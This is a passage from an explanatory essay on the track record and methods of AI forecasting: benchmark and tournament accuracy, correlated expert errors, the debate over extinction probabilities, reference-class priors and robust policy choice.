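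But the four outcomes were not independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If they were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, the chance of all four was the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The actual link was probably somewhere between independence and this maximum. The experts still did better, but how much better depends mainly on how strongly the outcomes were linked, which no one measured.

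One mistaken belief about the pace of progress can cause large forecasting errors on several benchmarks. Suppose an AI system solves 2% of a benchmark's problems, and that its odds of solving a problem double every three months. It will score 25% after one year and 84% after two. A forecaster who expects the odds to double every four months will predict 14% and 57%, and will also predict scores that are too low on every other benchmark that follows the same trend.

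Todd explains his own errors in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes. If other forecasters had the same doubt about the trend, their errors on mathematics, programming and time horizons are largely the same mistake.

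Results from outside AI show that forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not underestimate technology in general:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but they were less accurate here. In all these cases they expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast.

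### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

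Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions where little happened. Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would put the pooled forecast ahead of roughly 84% of individuals if their scores followed a normal distribution. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A simple trend forecast is therefore worth publishing alongside pooled expert forecasts of AI.

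The public has usually expected the least from AI. Its median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%. Experts sometimes expect more than superforecasters and sometimes less. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. LEAP's median dates for AI beating the superforecasters' baseline on ForecastBench, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

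All three dates may prove too late. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity here means that the difference was not statistically significant, so AI has not clearly beaten those forecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth.

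AI's progress in mathematics has surprised AI researchers as much as anyone. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. He thinks AI probably solved one in September 2026, although checking the result could take several years. If he is right, even LEAP's experts, who gave a 60% chance by 2040, expected it much too late on average. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

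Company leaders have generally made the opposite error. Todd's impression is that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, reports worse results in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures include predictions for 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

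The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a failure on the website and as a small error for Todd. But neither is a proper test. The website has graded very few predictions and picks them for their prominence, and one of its four failures is by a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton. Todd likewise credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the progress in mathematics, but once the outcome is known, it's easy to find someone who predicted it. Leaders also seldom state probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. To compare leaders fairly with LEAP's panel, researchers would have to ask them the same questions in advance.

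AI revenue has outpaced some of the most aggressive forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion by then. He reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Its authors wrote it as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

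Short-term accuracy has not been associated with any particular view of the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the survey about 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

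The tournament was a weak test of any link between long-term views and accuracy, because the groups differed little in accuracy and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More of its questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others concern labour force participation and the share of US GDP from software and information services, so they will also test eight-year forecasts of AI's economic effects.

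## Do the methods work without base rates and hard data?

Researchers have scored AI forecasts only where the outcome became known within a few years. An analyst who relies on a pooled forecast for 2050, or on a probability of human extinction, needs some reason to think that the methods also work where nobody can check them. The case for trusting them has four premises:

- Experts know something that helps to predict the outcome.
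- Their errors partly cancel when an analyst pools their answers.
- People who forecast well on questions with known answers also forecast well on the rest.
- AI develops steadily enough for weights and corrections from the past to remain valid.

If experts know nothing relevant, no formula for combining their forecasts can help. If their errors don't cancel, a large panel is little better than a small one. An analyst who weights all experts equally and doesn't adjust their forecasts need not assume that skill transfers between questions or that development is steady. However, anyone who recruits superforecasters for a long-range question is assuming that their skill carries over.

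### What experts could know

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that elicitation should build on the best available research and is worth doing only if that research won't give decision-makers enough knowledge in time. AI timelines meet this condition, since no experiment will reveal the date of HLMI before governments have to make decisions that depend on it.

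A harder condition to meet, which Morgan gives in the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, is that some people must have predictive expertise on the topic. He says that extensive knowledge often provides little basis for prediction. He is most doubtful about questions that depend on how individuals and societies behave, and least doubtful where experts can draw on empirical science and well-tested models. By this standard, a forecast of next year's benchmark scores is fairly safe. The date of HLMI is harder to forecast because, although the question is mostly technical, there is no well-tested model for it. Extinction is harder still, because it also depends on what governments, companies and criminals do.

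Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reach a similar conclusion from research on intuition. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied successful experts such as fire commanders. They agreed that skill develops only if the environment contains reliable cues and people can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders have no such cues, because any useful public information would already be in the price.

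The same person can meet these conditions for one task but not another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and their examples include weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. An AI researcher may learn within days whether a guess about a training run was right, but has never had feedback on a forecast of human-level AI. Kahneman and Klein warn that feedback on short-term tasks can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones, and that people can't tell from their confidence whether a judgement comes from real skill.

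Their conditions apply less directly to experts who reason explicitly. For example, a forecaster who starts from the cost of computing power can write down each step for others to check. Sarma and colleagues argue that some inputs to AI forecasts have predictive value, such as computing power trends and scaling laws (regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance). But no tested rule converts these inputs into a date by which machines can do every task. Experts therefore probably know more than other people about the inputs, but turning them into a date still depends on judgement that nobody has been able to train.

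### How many independent experts does a survey contain?

For n experts whose errors have a correlation of r, the earlier formula for conferring experts gives their average error a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, where σ² is the variance of one expert's error. With m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

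With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The table also includes the 1,714 people who forecast high-level machine intelligence for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,714 experts | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
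| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A larger survey hardly helps because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from person to person. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 1,714 answers still has a typical error 55% as large as a single expert's. Assuming independent errors would give a figure of 2.4%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this equivalent number can be remarkably low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, summarise the result as showing that an additional correlated expert usually contributes "very little".

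Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are in AI forecasts. We can't estimate the correlation from the spread of their answers, because an error that everyone makes moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. Such an error shows up only when the answers are compared with outcomes. Cooke and Kallen used seed questions to test real expert panels for dependence, and rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of the cases. They found the dependence weaker than many would have expected. However, the rejections tended to come from panels with more seed questions, so the tests with fewer questions may have missed dependence.

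Even careful scientists can share an error for a long time. Morgan cites a group of particle physicists that published recommended values for the speed of light. For over two decades, the uncertainty ranges around those values excluded the figure physicists accept today.

It therefore makes more sense to look for experts who are likely to make different errors than to survey more of the same kind. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, adding any number of similar experts would raise the effective number by less than 0.1. Adding one equally accurate outsider with independent errors would raise it by 1, to 4.3, but only if the outsider gets about 23% of the weight, rather than the 1% that equal weighting would give. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. An analyst who follows this advice should give each discipline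 a substantial share of the weight, even if one of them supplies most of the people. However, some of these people may know less about AI, so their individual errors could be larger.

### Does skill carry over to distant events?

Some forecasting habits, such as starting from a base rate and considering opposing arguments, should help with any question. Others help mainly with short-term questions. For example, someone who follows the news closely and updates often has an advantage on a question that resolves in three months, but someone forecasting 2050 today can't use news that hasn't come out yet.

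The best-known evidence on long-range forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that, 15 years later, these highly educated and experienced experts had clearly done no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. They conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on accidents, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao being conceived as boys rather than girls.

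This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If experts did no better than newspaper readers, political expertise didn't improve the forecasts, but both groups might still have done better than chance. Technology may also be more predictable than politics, since many companies pursue the same advances and no single person is likely to be indispensable. Comparing experts with novices also doesn't test whether the people who forecast best over one year forecast best over 20.

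A direct test requires the same people to answer questions with short and long deadlines. The 2022 persuasion tournament did this, so in 2030 researchers can check whether the participants who were most accurate in the first few years were also most accurate over all eight. So far, participants' accuracy is almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose estimates are better.

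Cross-validation of performance weights can't answer the question either, because it only tests whether skill carries over from some seed questions to others. O'Hagan points out that seed questions inevitably differ from the questions of interest, because someone already knows the answers to the seed questions.

Until there is better evidence, analysts should keep weights for long-range questions close to equal. If the correlation between short-range and long-range skill were 0.2, an expert who scored one standard deviation above average on short-range questions would probably be only 0.2 standard deviations above average on long-range ones. Weights that reflected the whole short-range advantage would be far too unequal.

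### Weights from a period of slow progress

Performance weights can also mislead when the pace of progress changes. Suppose expert D expects AI to keep improving at its old rate, while expert E expects it to speed up soon. They answer ten seed questions during a period of slow progress. D is well calibrated and gets a statistical accuracy of 0.83. E overestimated progress, so four of the true values fall below E's 5% quantile, four between that quantile and the median, and two above the median. E's statistical accuracy is about 0.006.

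If D's and E's distributions are equally informative and there is no cut-off, D gets 99% of the weight. D gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and E gives it 60%, so the pooled chance is about 10%, compared with 35% under equal weights. But the seed questions showed only that progress had not sped up by the time they resolved, and the forecast depends largely on whether progress will speed up later.

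Now suppose that progress does speed up, and the experts answer ten more questions. This time E has the perfect record, and D's errors mirror E's earlier ones. Their scores over all 20 questions are equal, so each gets half the weight, even though E is now the one who is right.

The analyst could discard the older questions, but would then have fewer left for measuring skill and would have to decide when the new period began. Conversely, an analyst who tests a panel only during rapid progress will give most weight to people who expect it to continue, and those people's forecasts will be too early if progress slows. Corrections for a group's past bias have the same weakness.

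Kahneman and Klein list conditions for replacing human judgement with an algorithm, and a weighting formula is a simple algorithm. These include a reliable way to measure the outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Short-term benchmark forecasts can meet the first two, at least for a while, but forecasts of when AI will transform the economy meet none of them.

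### The case against extinction probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest case against using such forecasts. It argues that a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on.

Insurers can justify their probability estimates with accident records. Astronomers have no record of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use nuclear test data and physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For human extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory. Jackson and colleagues also write that the risk-modelling methods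 engineers use for nuclear plants assume people can identify the possible failures in advance, whereas experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them.

That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and their answers differ enormously. The 2022 tournament produced these probabilities of extinction due to AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
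|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record on other questions can be a reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record would not show whether the forecaster overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

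These figures depend heavily on how the two forecasters are compared. Narayanan and Kapoor have them forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If those events also all have true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough.

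A calibration check can need even fewer events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. The forecaster expects about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If the 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Overestimates like this are therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 300 independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster who does well on other rare events might not do well on AI. The objection holds for extinction, though more because data are missing than because scoring rules are flawed.

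Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Pooling would not remove this shared bias. They accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They leave those reasons aside because they place the burden of proof on anyone who uses a high estimate to justify restricting people's freedom. That is a principle about political justification, not evidence that the risk is low.

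Their argument doesn't extend to all AI forecasting. They support forecasts of well-defined milestones and economic effects, because people can build a track record on them. They are more critical of surveys of researchers, and say policymakers should ignore those that present only aggregate numbers. They also warn that a precise definition can make a milestone less meaningful. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

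### The case for stating a probability anyway

Supporters of forecasting, including AI Impacts, reply that policy rests on guesses anyway. Ezra Karger adds that policymakers who debate AI risk seldom state their guesses. If a group publishes its estimates, others can at least say whether they are more or less worried and explain what they think the group has missed.

A decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety law costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If p is the chance without the law, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × $10 trillion, which equals the cost when p is 1%. A government that cares only about expected cost is therefore acting as if p were below 1% if it rejects the law and above 1% if it adopts it, even if it declines to estimate p.

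Vague language doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor want to drop the "charade of quantification", and point out that people misread numbers. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of disaster and described her view as optimistic. But people also misread words. Morgan reports that when senior members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisory board put numbers on terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines, the lowest probabilities they would call "likely" differed by a factor of about 10,000. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that a number also allows others to score the forecaster later.

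A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that if forecasts about AI risk are unreliable, so is their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

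These are good replies to anyone who thinks a government can do without probabilities, but they don't show that an elicited number is better than the implicit one it replaces. For the calculation above, a government also needs to know only whether p is above or below 1%, not whether it is 3% or 6%. A risk researcher commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends setting such thresholds first, because a probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to specific decisions.

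Thresholds help less when the stakes are extreme. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much, the law is worthwhile at any p above 0.001%. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit such low probabilities, and changing the response format alters answers in this range by far more than a factor of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies belief in God even if the chance that he exists is tiny.

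### Building a prior from reference classes

When there is no base rate for the event itself, an analyst can start from a broader class, such as ambitious technologies that researchers have seriously tried to build. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, constructed a prior for AGI this way in 2021. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of attempts. Reference classes suggest the chance that the first attempt would have succeeded, and each failure lowers the chance for the next. If the first chance is 1/K and n attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next m attempts is

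m/(K + n + m − 1)

Suppose that each year counts as one attempt and the first 70 have failed. If K is 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. It is 5.6% if K is 100 and 0.9% if K is 1,000.

The definition of an attempt matters even more. Research has grown enormously since 1956, so a year of it now may equal many early years. If the next ten years count for as much as the previous 70, the chance with a K of 300 rises from 2.6% to 16%.

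This method makes the analyst state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, and it provides a starting point when experts can't agree on one. But it ignores most of what people know about AI. If attempts are counted in years, the formula gives the same result whether current systems can barely write a sentence or can do most office work. The analyst still has to update the prior on such evidence, and experts disagree about by how much.

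### Conditional questions and early indicators

A government can't decide what to do from a single probability of catastrophe, because that number combines the danger of the technology with the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment.

The answers are easy to misinterpret, because governments may adopt a policy for the same reasons that make a catastrophe likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will prove dangerous, and a government has an 80% chance of passing a strict law if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Without the law, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if AI is dangerous and 0.1% if it isn't, and the law halves both. A well-informed expert would then put the chance of catastrophe at about 3.4% if the law passes and 0.6% if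 it doesn't, so the law appears to multiply the risk by five even though it halves it.

To avoid this, question writers can specify that the government's decision is unrelated to how dangerous AI turns out to be. But then the situation is artificial, and nobody can score the answer. Even with an ordinary conditional question, researchers can score only the forecast for the policy the government actually chooses.

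Early indicators are easier to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming slow progress if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Agreeing on such triggers in advance makes bad news harder to explain away.

Information from indicators may arrive too late if progress is fast, and AI companies, which can best measure the automation of research, may not want to share it. Indicators may also fail to settle the main dispute. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even the best short-term question would have narrowed the gap between the two sides only slightly.

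### Publishing several distributions, or a range

Morgan generally prefers to show experts' distributions side by side instead of combining them, because a combined curve may not represent anyone's judgement when experts use very different models of how the world works. He also chooses experts to cover all the main views in a field, not to form a statistically representative sample. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, supports this approach, noting that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official risk assessments suggest.

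Separate curves also show at once whether a panel agrees or is split into groups, but they leave the pooling to the reader. A minister who sees ten curves may pick the most convenient one or average them by eye, which is a pooling rule that nobody can inspect.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates also objects to averages, arguing that they mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but would rather show the whole distribution. The distribution is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for more research, but a government that has to act now may need the mean.

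An analyst can also report a range of probabilities, such as 0.25% to 12%, which covers the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament. Everyone in this range would support the safety law if its threshold were 0.1% and oppose it if its threshold were 20%. At the actual threshold of 1%, they would disagree, so the range alone can't determine whether to support the law.

New evidence may not narrow such a range much. If everyone agrees that a new result doubles the odds of catastrophe, the range moves to between 0.5% and 21%, but the odds at the top are still 54 times those at the bottom. The limits also depend on the choice of forecasters, and including the superforecasters would bring the lower limit close to zero.

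### Choosing policies that work under many distributions

If the experts can't agree on a probability, a government can look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever expert is right. Suppose it can do nothing, spend $1 billion on a monitoring programme that reduces the risk by 5%, or impose strict limits on AI development that cost $500 billion and reduce the risk by 50%. The table gives each option's total expected cost in billions of dollars, including expected damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

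| Chance of catastrophe without action | Do nothing | Monitoring | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 501 |
| 1% | 100 | 96 | 550 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,141 | 1,100 |

Each option is the cheapest for one of the three probabilities. One way to choose is to compare their maximum regret, the most that each could cost beyond the best option. It is about $41 billion for monitoring, $100 billion for doing nothing and $500 billion for strict limits, so monitoring is the most robust choice.

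Monitoring would still fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless it had other benefits, because it costs slightly more than it saves when the risk is negligible. Their test checks a policy at the lowest risk in the range, whereas maximum regret covers the whole range.

Robust methods still require someone to judge probabilities. If the table also included a 30% chance of catastrophe, doing nothing would cost $3,000 billion, monitoring $2,851 billion and strict limits $2,000 billion. Strict limits would then have the lowest maximum regret. Someone has to decide whether 30% is plausible enough to include, and the people who disagree about the forecast will probably disagree about this too.

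Sarma and colleagues would rely less on choosing a single permanent policy. They compare AI policy to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious attack without first agreeing how likely it is. A government could start monitoring now, draft stricter measures, and decide in advance which indicators would trigger them. This is less burdensome than imposing strict limits immediately, but it works only if the warning comes early enough to act on.
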